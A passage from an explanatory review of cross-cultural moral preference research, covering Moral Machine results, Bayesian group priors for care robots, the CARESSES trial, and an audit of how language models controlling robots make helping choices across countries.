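- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, China and Taiwan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, plus France and some places with a history of French rule.

The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally, were about the same in all three clusters.

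Some of the differences between countries correlate with other facts about them. People in individualistic countries more strongly preferred saving more lives and saving the young. In countries with greater economic inequality, people favoured executives over homeless people more strongly (a correlation of 0.41). Countries that were culturally further from the United States according to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, tended to have Moral Machine results less similar to those of the United States (a correlation of 0.49). These correlations suggest that the answers reflect real differences between the countries and aren't just random clicking.

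The boundaries between clusters are much less certain. Awad and colleagues checked their method by cutting the tree into nine groups and comparing these with the nine groups of an established cultural map. The best one-to-one pairing of groups matched 54% of the countries, which is far better than chance, but many countries were grouped unexpectedly. Brazil is with Russia, Poland and Ukraine, and Vietnam is with Britain and the United States. They also used two statistical measures of how well the clusters fit the data. When the number of clusters was small, one rival method outperformed theirs on one measure and another rival did so on the other.

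Putting the preferences on a common scale also affects how countries are grouped. Judging by the researchers' plots, countries differ by less than 0.1 in their preference for staying on course but by about 0.4 in their preference for humans over pets. After standardisation, both preferences count equally in the grouping.

### A score of zero

Country results from the Moral Machine also exist in a rescaled form, in which the scores for each attribute run from 0 to 1. On sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00. It would be natural to conclude that people in Japan don't care how many die, or even prefer to save fewer. In fact, zero only means that Japan has the weakest preference among the ranked countries. The simplest way to produce such a scale is

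$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{country's effect} - \text{lowest effect}}{\text{highest effect} - \text{lowest effect}}$$

Awad and colleagues plot country effects for sparing more lives that range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If those values are the ends of the scale used for the country scores, the effect is about 0.4 in Japan and 0.54 in the United States. Respondents would then have saved the larger group about 70% of the time in Japan and 77% in the United States. A robot that treated the scores as strengths of preference would exaggerate this gap of seven percentage points into the difference between not caring about the number of lives saved and caring a good deal.

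Scores for different attributes can't be compared. The country with the strongest preference for staying on course scores 1 for that attribute, but its effect is only about 0.09. Japan scores 0 for sparing more people, even though its preference for doing so is much stronger than that.

Awad and colleagues found that the preference for saving the young over older people is weaker in a group of Asian countries. People misreport this result too. Fleischfresser's magazine article about the experiment, *How morally egalitarian are we?*, says that these countries would rather save older people than the young.

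### The same dilemmas elsewhere

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one. In Footbridge, the bystander has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Averaged across countries, 81% of participants endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

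Willingness to sacrifice one person varied a good deal, both between East and West and within each. Respondents in China and Japan were much less willing than respondents in the United States. But the United States is among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones, so earlier studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the gap between East and West. Asian countries differed greatly from one another, which is a reason not to give them all the same prior.

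Awad and colleagues proposed that some of this variation comes from relational mobility, how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. People who endorse sacrifices can seem untrustworthy, and this is a bigger problem for someone who can't easily find new friends. In the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated positively with willingness to sacrifice in all three dilemmas (0.56 to 0.67). Asian countries accounted for most of the pattern.

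In *Revised analysis shows relational mobility predicts sacrificial behavior in Footbridge*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2020) reanalysed the data with a different statistical model and included countries with fewer than 200 respondents. The link between relational mobility and endorsing a sacrifice became stronger in Footbridge but disappeared in Switch and Loop. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to Claessens et al*, accepted that this could be right. They noted that all the experiments they knew of in which endorsing a sacrifice made someone look bad had used Footbridge or a similar dilemma, and that two experiments using only Switch had found no such effect. If the reanalysis is right, nobody knows why countries differ on Switch and Loop. Both analyses used the same dataset, so a cultural explanation can depend heavily on choices researchers make after collecting the data.

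Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, recruited people through 140 laboratories in 45 countries instead of a viral website. About two-thirds of the 27,502 people who finished were women. Participants rated sacrifices from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). In all three clusters of countries, they found a sacrifice less acceptable if it required personal force, such as pushing the victim with a pole instead of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. In the main analysis, personal force lowered ratings by 0.59 points in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern.

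Bago and colleagues also tested whether personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. The evidence for this was overwhelming in the Western cluster but inconclusive in the other two. Uneven samples make it hard to tell whether this is a cultural difference. The researchers planned for 1,800 people per cluster after exclusions but ended up with 2,971 in the Western cluster, 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern. The main analysis excluded 81% of participants, many because they already knew this kind of dilemma. With everyone included, the trolley version gave strong evidence in the Eastern cluster too, but a similar speedboat dilemma still didn't.

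Bago and colleagues sorted their countries into the three clusters from the Moral Machine, so their study doesn't test whether those clusters are the right ones. It does support the pattern in the larger surveys that cultures mostly agree on the direction of a preference but differ in its strength.

### Young men with internet access

People chose to take part in the Moral Machine, and they were not typical of their countries. The trolley study used the same website and has the same problem. Of its participants who described themselves, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers in the driverless-car study to match the US population's age, sex, income and education. Every preference kept its direction except the weak one for pedestrians over passengers, and the strongest effects barely changed.

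That is reassuring about the broad results for the United States. But reweighting assumes that, for example, retired women who visit a website about driverless-car crashes think like retired women who don't. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't repeat the reweighting for the other 129 countries, some of which had barely more than 100 respondents.

Their other defence is that the sample resembles the people most likely to buy driverless cars early, who are young, male and keen on technology. This is a fair point about cars, but it counts against using the data for care robots, whose users will mostly be old and in many cases women.

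### No option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine made visitors choose which of two groups to save. Bigman and Gray repeated some of its dilemmas, then added an option to treat both groups equally. Fleischfresser reports that 87.7% of participants saved the women when they had to choose between men and women. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Bigman and Gray compare the forced choice to asking whether a car should kill black or white people. The totals might show a racial bias, but that wouldn't show that anyone wanted cars to act on it.

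Awad and colleagues replied that the wording mattered, because people who like the idea of a car that treats children and elderly people equally might feel differently about one that kills them indiscriminately. They also published new data from the original site, where visitors could adjust nine sliders after each session to show how much each attribute mattered to them. The middle of a slider meant equal treatment. Visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, but they preferred equal treatment across sex, fitness and social status, and between passengers and pedestrians.

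The sliders are probably the better guide, but they favoured the visitor's earlier choices, because each one started at a position based on those choices and stayed there unless the visitor moved it. This makes the preference for equality more convincing, since people had to move the sliders to express it, and the preference for the young a little less convincing. For four of the nine attributes, the Moral Machine seems to have recorded how people break a tie when forced to, so a robot that used those results as a prior would discriminate where most people would prefer equal treatment.

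### From fatal crashes to daily care

Even with a perfect sample and an equal-treatment option, the survey would have covered only crashes. Awad and colleagues list several ways they simplified these crashes. Every death was certain, and visitors always knew who was a child and who was a doctor. The researchers also didn't vary whether the visitor was related to anyone involved. They say their earlier work found that this made little difference, but that work was also about driverless cars.

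The woman who refuses her pill is in almost the opposite position. Nobody knows whether missing it will harm her. The robot knows her personally and will still be there tomorrow. She is the person the decision affects, not someone choosing between strangers. None of the nine attributes concerns respecting a refusal or keeping a secret, so a designer who adapts the dilemmas to robots has to get weights for both from another source.

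The best argument for using the data anyway is that the answers may reflect wider attitudes. If people in unequal countries treat rich and poor characters less equally, their answers probably aren't only about cars. Awad and colleagues link the weaker preference for the young in collectivist countries to the respect those cultures give to older people. But respect for an elderly woman could mean accepting her refusal to take a pill or having her family make sure she takes it, and a robot can't learn from the survey which she would want.

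Some evidence also suggests that the cultural patterns don't extend to everyday morality. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* examined how justifiable people in different countries considered fare dodging, cheating on taxes, taking bribes and claiming benefits they weren't entitled to. Relational mobility, which had seemed to explain answers to the trolley problem, had no clear relationship with any of these judgements. However, these acts differ from the decisions a care robot makes. The ACCOMPANY focus groups did discuss refusals and privacy, but they were far too small to compare cultures.

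## Can data from a cultural group stand in for an individual user?

When the woman who refuses her pill is new to the robot, a prior based on her country at least gives it a starting point. If surveys showed that most people there would want the nurse told, the robot could assume that she would too, and drop that assumption if she turned out to be different.

*Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) explains that without cultural information to start from, either someone has to take the user through a long and tedious set-up, or the robot has to learn her habits one by one and does only part of its job in the meantime. But a robot with only cultural information will treat people as stereotypes, for example by assuming that all British women have tea at five. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give the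 group data, and how quickly the user's own answers should replace it.

### People within groups

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, developed a model that handles this trade-off and applied it to answers from the Moral Machine. The model is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior and revises it as evidence comes in. It is also hierarchical, so each person's prior comes from a group, and the model estimates the preferences of the group and its members at the same time.

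For a single person, the model works much like the weighted sum in the pill example. It first translates the characters who survive into more general features, so that a female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor. The value of an outcome Θ to that person is

$$u(\Theta)=w^{\top}F(\Theta)$$

where *F*(Θ) counts how often each feature occurs and *w* lists the person's weights for those features. The model then compares the outcome of swerving, Θ<sub>1</sub>, with the outcome of staying on course, Θ<sub>0</sub>:

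$$P(\text{swerve})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(u(\Theta_1)-u(\Theta_0)\right)}}$$

This is the equation from the kidney study in another form, with two outcomes in place of two patients.

The group comes in through an assumption about where the weights come from:

$$w_i\sim\text{Normal}(w^g,\Sigma^g)$$

In this equation, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the set of weights for person *i*, *w<sup>g</sup>* is the average for her group, and members' weights form a bell curve around that average. Σ<sup>g</sup> describes how widely members differ on each feature and which weights tend to vary together. For example, Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too, so evidence about one changes the estimate for the other. Similarly, a user's answer about pills might give a care robot some information about her attitude to privacy.

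After two questions, a person's estimated weights are close to the group's average, but after two hundred they depend almost entirely on her own answers. As an illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 decisions by 99 people in Denmark, and the three Danes whose weights they plotted still differed from one another.

### Who was in the group

To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 decisions of 10,000 Moral Machine visitors and drew samples of between 4 and 128 people. The program learned from each person's first eight decisions and then predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

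- one set of weights shared by everyone, with a separate weight for each character, such as "old man"
- one set of weights shared by everyone, with weights for general features, such as "old"
- separate weights for each person, learned only from that person's answers

The hierarchical model and both models with shared weights made better predictions as the samples grew. The model that treated each person separately couldn't improve, because it didn't use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over that model to the information from the group.

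Other people's answers therefore help when a user has given only eight of her own. The test doesn't show that those people should come from her culture, however, because Kim and colleagues picked them at random from the website's visitors and treated everyone in a sample as one group. To find out whether culture is the right grouping, researchers would have to test whether, for example, a sample of Danes predicts a Danish user's answers better than a random sample of the same size. They should also try grouping people by age, religion or answers to earlier questions, since any of these might work better than nationality.

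Kim and colleagues also found that, in 22,451 decisions by visitors in the United States, people tended to take longer when the model was less certain what they would choose. They hope to use response times as extra evidence, since a quick answer suggests a strong preference. Learning more from each answer would reduce the need for a group prior, although in a care home a slow answer may only mean that the user didn't hear the question.

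### How many answers it takes to overrule the group

A single weight is enough to show what a prior does to an unusual user. Suppose the weight describes how much a user wants the robot to tell the nurse about a refused pill. If the weight is positive the robot tells the nurse, and if it is negative the robot leaves her alone. The average in her cultural group is +1. Her own answers average −1, but they vary from one occasion to the next, with a variance of 4. The robot's estimate of her weight is

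$$\text{estimate}=\frac{\dfrac{\mu}{\tau^2}+\dfrac{n\bar{y}}{\sigma^2}}{\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}+\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2}}$$

where μ is the group average, *n* is the number of answers she has given, *ȳ* is their average and σ² is their variance. The remaining term, τ², is the prior variance, which says how much the designer expects members of the group to differ from one another.

With a prior variance of 1, the estimate after four answers is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0, and the robot respects her refusals from the fifth answer onwards. With a prior variance of 0.25, the estimate after four answers is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = +0.6, and it takes sixteen answers to reach zero.

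| Answers from the user | Estimate with prior variance 1 | Estimate with prior variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.88 |
| 4 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| 8 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 16 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 40 | −0.82 | −0.43 |

Using the prior is equivalent to averaging the user's real answers with σ²/τ² imaginary answers from a typical member of the group. The wider prior is equivalent to four imaginary answers and the narrower one to sixteen. If the user refuses a pill once a month and the robot learns one answer each time, the narrower prior will delay the change by a year.

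A narrow prior assigns very low probability to users like her. If the group's weights had a variance of 0.25, a weight of −1 would be four standard deviations below the average, and only about one member in 30,000 would have a weight that low. With a variance of 1, about one in 44 would.

A designer can easily make the prior too narrow by basing its variance on the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the group's average, instead of on how much people differ. Suppose a survey of 400 people finds an average of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.05, so the prior variance would be 0.05², or 0.0025, and the group would count as 1,600 answers. A larger survey would make the prior even narrower. Kim and colleagues' model avoids this mistake by estimating the spread among members from the data, though the estimate will be too small if the people surveyed are more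 alike than the robot's users.

Making the prior very wide isn't a complete solution. With a prior variance of 4, a single stray answer of −3 from a typical user would move the estimate from +1 to −1. A bell curve can also be the wrong shape for the group. If half the group are at +3 and the other half at −1, the average is +1, but a robot that starts there has the wrong weight for everyone.

### Two groups of Americans

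The right prior variance depends on how much members of a real group differ. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some behavioural evidence. They had 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, play an online cooking game. Because earlier research describes Latinos as more collectivist, they predicted that the Latino participants would be more generous.

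Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook, actually a computer program, had to walk further and kept calling for help. Participants could leave an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Oliveira and colleagues report an *F* statistic of 11.81, which compares the variation between the groups with the variation inside them. For two groups and 300 people, it converts into a share of the total variance as follows:

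$$\frac{F}{F+298}=\frac{11.81}{309.81}\approx 0.038$$

Group membership therefore explains about 4% of the variance in sharing, and the other 96% is variation among people in the same group. Knowing whether a participant was Latino or White would reduce the typical error in guessing her sharing by only about 2%.

Even that 4% may not all be cultural. Women made up 78% of the White participants but 52% of the Latino ones, and the White participants were about twice as likely to call themselves politically centrist. Oliveira and colleagues note that both sex and politics influenced how people played. Experience during the game also affected how much people shared. In the second round, participants took the harder side of the kitchen and a random half received help. Those who received it shared significantly more in the third round than in the first. By the third round, the difference between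 Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant.

Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to train one software agent on each group's first round. On a scale where having an onion in its own pot was worth 1, the agent trained on Latino participants valued the other cook having an onion at 0.27, and the agent trained on White participants valued it at 0.08. The agents kept these values in six new kitchen layouts. They also used them in a different task to decide whether to give savings to a poorer agent, and the Latino-trained agent gave more often. The researchers had to tell the agents that money in this task corresponded to onions in the game. They didn't check whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way when giving away money.

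The study shows that a program can learn a group's average behaviour. But each agent has a single set of values, so the agents don't capture the variation within the group. If a robot treated the value of 0.27 as a fact about a particular Latino user, its prior variance would be zero, and her answers could never change its estimate.

### What a country tells you about a person

Comparisons between countries might be more informative, since two groups in one country share laws, schools and television. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, analysed a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing $1,000 between someone close to them, such as a relative or neighbour, and a random stranger from the same country, and then between a stranger from the same country and one from anywhere in the world. Half the participants were asked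 what would be morally right, and they gave nearly the same answers as the rest.

Each person received a universalism score from 0 (giving all the money to the closer person) to 100 (giving it all to the more distant one), with an equal split scoring 50. Country averages ranged from about 25 in China to about 45 in Ethiopia, but country explained only 8.4% of the variance in individual scores. Across the whole sample, 27% of people divided the money equally and 6% always gave everything to the closer person.

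Cappelen and colleagues caution that some of the variation between individuals may be measurement error, which would make country look less important than it is. If answers to the money questions are about as stable as the dilemma judgements in *How stable are moral judgments* (a correlation of 0.66), a rough correction raises the share of variation explained by country from 8.4% to about 13% (8.4/0.66). If half of the variation is error, the share is 17%.

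By the update formula, knowing a user's country tells a robot little about her weights. If the scale is set so that weights have a variance of 1 worldwide, and the variance of a user's answers is still 4, a prior based on everyone in the world counts as four answers. Once the robot knows the user's country, the remaining variance is 0.916, so the prior counts as 4/0.916, or 4.37 answers. Knowing her country is therefore equivalent to about 0.37 of an answer from her. If country explains 17% of the variance, the higher estimate, this rises to about 0.8 of an answer. Country would have to explain half of the variance to be equivalent to four answers.

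This calculation depends on the answer variance, and group data would be more useful if users were much less consistent than in the example. It also uses a figure about sharing money, because nobody has measured how much a person's country explains their attitude to robots that report refused pills. With the answer variance at 4, country would have to explain more than 20% of the variance in attitudes for a new resident's nationality to be more useful than her answer to one question. That threshold is well above 8.4%, but only a little above the higher estimate of 17%.

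Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, came to a similar conclusion about values in general. They analysed three international survey datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. That gives a designer some reason to start with a substantial weight for autonomy whatever the user's background. But the surveys asked about values in the abstract, and someone who values autonomy highly may still want the nurse told about her pills.

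Fischer and Schwartz concluded that only conformity values fit the pattern expected of values that members of a culture share. This could matter in the pill case, because a user's attitude to refusing medicine may depend partly on how strongly she feels that people should follow a doctor's instructions. If cultural data help a care robot at all, they may help here, but researchers would need to test the connection.

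### Mistaking the average for the person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. In its simplest form, a robot learns that a group is above average and concludes that a particular member is too. A subtler version is to assume that a correlation between countries also holds between individuals. People in individualistic countries are more inclined to spare the young in the Moral Machine's dilemmas, but it doesn't follow that more individualistic people within a country are too. Cappelen and colleagues checked a correlation at both levels and found that more universalist individuals and people in more universalist countries both reported helping strangers more often, though they point out that the two results could have differed.

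People with a college degree were more universalist than those without one in rich Western countries, but less universalist in low- and middle-income countries. A robot that applied the Western pattern to a college graduate in a poorer country would adjust its estimate of that user's universalism in the wrong direction.

The robot also has to work out which group a user belongs to. Awad and colleagues' clusters group people by country, so every resident of a care home in London would start with the same Western averages, including a Hindu widow who grew up in Gujarat. Appearance is no more reliable. In an example from Bruno and colleagues, the robot sees an elderly woman in a sari and concludes that she is Indian, but a woman who has lived in Leicester all her life might wear one too.

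Even if a robot identifies everyone's culture correctly, it could treat two users differently because of their ethnic origin. For example, when two women refuse the same pill and neither has told the robot what she wants, it might report only the one whose ethnic group would, on average, want that. Each woman might reasonably object, and in England the care provider could be breaking equality law. If so, hard ethics would rule out the policy, however accurate the averages were. Oliveira and colleagues raise the related danger that an agent trained on a group's behaviour may pick up the group's prejudices, and they suggest filters on what such an agent learns and does.

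### Robots that guess and then ask

CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that began in 2017, tried to use cultural information without stereotyping people. According to *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017), it aimed to treat a user's national culture as a hint about her identity while allowing for differences between individuals.

The robot described by Bruno and colleagues stores its knowledge in three layers. The first contains general concepts, such as greetings or breakfast, the second records how likely each concept is to apply to people of a given culture, and the third holds facts about the particular user. When the robot has no information about the user, it makes an "educated guess" from the cultural layer and asks her to confirm it. Bruno and colleagues hypothesised that the robot would then have to ask fewer questions.

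Specialists in transcultural nursing, which studies how culture affects care, wrote sample scenes for the designers. In the scene with the sari, the robot greets the woman with a namaste and asks for her full name, then offends her by using her first name. It notices that she looks annoyed, apologises and calls her "Auntie". An apology can put right a mistake like this, but it wouldn't help much if the robot had told the nurse because it wrongly guessed that the user wanted it to.

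Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, tested the system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. The 33 residents who completed the trial had an average age of 82. Fifteen identified primarily with English culture, fifteen with Indian culture and three with Japanese culture. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three groups:

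- Twelve residents had a robot that knew their cultural background. With an English resident it might start by waving and talking about football or the Second World War. In the second week it relied more on what the resident had said.
- Eleven had a control robot with a more limited, generic set of cultural information. It might bow to an English resident and ask whether he liked sumo wrestling. It also adjusted to his answers in the second week.
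- Ten had no robot and received their usual care.

Residents with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks. They talked to it, listened to music, watched videos, played games and contacted relatives. Before and after, everyone completed a health questionnaire that included a score out of 100 for emotional wellbeing:

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with cultural information | 83.0 | 89.3 |
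| Control robot | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Usual care | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The difference between residents with the culturally informed robot and those who received usual care was statistically significant (p = 0.019). Much of it came from the fall in the usual-care group. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot. Loneliness and physical health didn't change significantly.

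Residents with the culturally informed robot did better on average than those with the control robot, but none of the comparisons between the robots that Papadopoulos and colleagues report reached significance, so the trial does not establish that the cultural starting point helped. The comparisons of overall mental health and of how much emotional problems limited residents' usual activities came close, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.07. After two weeks, residents' average rating of how well the robot dealt with their culture was 22.4 out of 28 for the culturally informed robot and 21.3 for the control. With about a dozen people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

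A clear difference would still have been hard to interpret. *The CARESSES study protocol* describes the control robot as having the same functions but handling culture in a less valid and reliable way. Besides starting with worse guesses, it drew fewer conclusions from what people told it. If an English resident said he liked sumo, the culturally informed robot would guess that he might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture, but the control robot would not. A more useful comparison would be a robot that made no cultural guesses and asked each resident about his interests.

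Generalising from one answer to related topics is the same idea as the linked weights in Kim and colleagues' model, and it can fail in the same way as a group prior. The man may like sumo because he used to wrestle. A woman who refuses one pill because it makes her dizzy may happily follow all her doctor's other advice. A robot that concluded she distrusted doctors would have stereotyped her from one answer.

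In care homes, group data should also matter less over time. The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive* suggests that a robot that entertains the public could be designed around local tastes, but that for a robot serving the same few people for a long time, adapting to their changing preferences might be more important.

The CARESSES trial can't show whether cultural assumptions would serve residents well in moral choices. The robots tailored their greetings, conversation and entertainment. Papadopoulos and colleagues thought medicine reminders might have helped, but left them out because of ethical concerns.

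## Do language models that control robots follow local moral preferences?

Every robot described so far needed somebody to give it values, as ranks, weights or assumptions about a culture. A robot controlled by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will make moral choices without being given any. When the woman refuses her pill, the model will choose a response that depends on patterns it learned in training, even if the robot's designers never thought about refused medicine. The robot then has moral defaults that its manufacturer may never have examined.

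Those defaults might happen to suit local users, since models learn from text in many languages. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tests this by checking whether the choices of four language models vary between countries in the same way as people's answers to the Moral Machine.

### Whom to assist first

Ng and Kasneci changed the Moral Machine's question from whom to spare to whom a robot should assist first when it can help only one side. They used nine reviews of robotics research, covering 8,016 studies, to find the settings where social robots are most common. They then combined three settings with three of the Moral Machine's attributes:

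| Setting | Many or few | Young or old | Higher or lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Dementia therapy for three residents or one | Calming session for a child or a grandparent | Rehabilitation for a CEO or a homeless patient |
| Education | Tutoring for five failing students or two | Respirator for a student in their 20s or their 70s | Robotics kit for a prize-winning student or an ordinary one |
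| Public services | Smoke evacuation for three wheelchair users or one | Benefits renewal for a young adult or an older one | Last ticket for a celebrity or an ordinary traveller |

The harm is similar whichever person goes without help. In the calming scenario, a companion robot has time for one ten-minute session before it shuts down for the night. An autistic ten-year-old and a grandparent with mild dementia both need the session, and each will have a terrible night without it. The model has to choose between them by answering A or B.

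In April 2025, Ng and Kasneci put the scenarios to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They used English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, and wrote each prompt in four styles. That makes 144 prompts, and each of the four models answered every prompt 100 times, for 57,600 decisions in total. (Their appendix lists the DeepSeek model as "deepseek-chat", which was then the company's label for its V3 model, so those results may not be R1's.)

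### Comparing the order of countries

The Moral Machine's rescaled country scores and a model's percentages are on different scales, so Ng and Kasneci compared only the order of the countries. The United States scores 0.68 on saving more people, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. A model that follows local preferences should therefore help the larger group most often in English, followed by Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

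Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. It looks at every pair of countries and counts the pairs that the model puts in the right order and the wrong order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a model helps the larger group in 95 of 100 runs in English, 80 in Spanish, 90 in Chinese and 80 in Japanese. It orders four of the six pairs of countries correctly, wrongly puts China above Mexico, and ties Mexico with Japan. Tau is then (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

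A model that always helps the larger group ties on every pair and scores 0. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the differences, so results of 100, 99, 98 and 97 would score a perfect 1, even though gaps that small could easily be chance. Results of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would also score 1, although that model usually helps the smaller group.

### What the models chose

Across 864 pairs, the models got only 74 more right than wrong, for an overall agreement of +0.086. Mistral Large accounts for 68 of those 74.

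| Model | Tau | Prompts with the same answer in all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +0.315 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | +0.069 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | +0.009 | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.051 | 60% |

The models' answers varied least between countries when the choice was between helping a larger or a smaller group. In nearly half of the results for these scenarios, the answers didn't distinguish the country from the others, usually because the model helped the larger group every time. The share was 23% for dementia therapy and 69% for the hotel evacuation.

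Whether the higher-status person was helped could depend on the model. In the American scenarios, DeepSeek helped that person 3% of the time on average and Gemini 90%. GPT-4o's rate of helping the homeless patient before the CEO was often 100%, but so was its rate of helping the celebrity before the ordinary traveller. The models' preferences about age also varied with the setting. In Chinese, they strongly favoured the child over the grandparent at home, but usually favoured the older adult at the benefits kiosk. Each combination of setting and attribute had only one scenario, so other details of the story may have mattered more than age. For example, the older adult at the kiosk has a degenerative condition, while the younger one is recovering from an accident.

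Ng and Kasneci also report that the models were well calibrated in about 31% of English and Spanish cases but only about 18% of Chinese and Japanese ones. A set of 100 answers counted as well calibrated if more of its pairings with other countries were in the right order than in the wrong order, and if the model chose the larger, younger or higher-status side at least half the time.

This gap is weaker evidence of a Western bias than it looks. On the ordering test alone, 40% of English and Spanish results pass, as do 41% of Chinese and Japanese results. The difference comes entirely from the other test, which many Chinese and Japanese results failed because the model favoured the smaller, older or lower-status side. About two-thirds of the well-calibrated English and Spanish results were nearly or completely rigid. For example, a model that always helps the larger group in English will be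 well calibrated for the United States as long as it does so less consistently in Japanese.

### Four ways to prompt

Each style of prompt after the plain one adds something to the style before it:

- The plain prompt describes only the robot and the dilemma, and tau was +0.051.
- The country prompt adds that the robot is in, say, Japan, serves local citizens and should make decisions that typically reflect local values. Tau was again +0.051.
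- The reasoning prompt also asks the model to think step by step. Tau fell to −0.079.
- The examples prompt also describes how people in that country tend to decide, and notes that some decide differently. Tau rose to +0.319.

Telling the models where they were therefore didn't help on average. Asking them to reason cut the share of prompts that got the same answer every time from 59% to 27%, but the new variation was as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

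The improvement from examples is harder to interpret because Ng and Kasneci wrote them to match each country's Moral Machine scores, so the prompt gave the models part of the answer. Ng and Kasneci argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o didn't improve at all and results on numbers got worse, but the models may just have ignored the hint sometimes. The result shows that some models can follow a description of local preferences, but it doesn't show that they already knew those preferences. A designer who writes such a description is in effect supplying a cultural prior in words, which has all the problems of using a group's average for one person.

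### From fatal crashes to therapy sessions

In their audit, Ng and Kasneci assume that if Americans care more than Japanese people about saving the larger group in a crash, they also care more about giving the larger group a therapy session. They say they can't verify this, but argue that both situations force a choice between people when there isn't enough help for everyone, and that a country's position relative to others should transfer more reliably than the exact strength of its preferences.

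That is plausible for numbers but less plausible for status, because Moral Machine visitors preferred equal treatment when they could choose it. A model that refuses to put a CEO ahead of a homeless patient might be doing what people in all four countries would want. Ng and Kasneci accept that a robot shouldn't follow a local tendency that conflicts with people's rights or with anti-discrimination law.

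The claim about Western calibration needs a stronger assumption. The order of countries must carry over, and people everywhere must also still favour the larger, younger and higher-status side when nobody is going to die. Asking people in the four countries about the nine scenarios would test both.

Another weakness is that option A was always the larger, younger or higher-status side. To check whether the models tended to choose A regardless of what it described, Ng and Kasneci subtracted 5 or 10 percentage points from every result, and tau barely changed. But subtracting the same amount from every country can't reverse the countries' order. If a model has a stronger bias towards the first option in Spanish than in Japanese, only swapping the options would reveal it.

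### Is it the language or the country?

Ng and Kasneci deliberately changed language and country together, because a robot in Japan will usually speak Japanese. This makes the test realistic, but it leaves unclear whether language or country caused any difference in the answers. In the plain prompts, language is the only clue to the country, and a Spanish prompt could come from Spain or Mexico. A slightly stronger word in one translation could also change the answers.

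Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, varied language and nationality separately. They gave two questionnaires about values to ten American and ten Chinese models, in English or Chinese, and told each model that it was American, that it was Chinese, or nothing about its nationality. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in the language of either group brought the answers slightly closer to that group's, and telling the model it had that group's nationality had a similar effect. On one questionnaire, the lean towards American answers was about seven times as large as either effect, so neither language nor nationality did much to overcome the models' defaults, at least on questionnaires.

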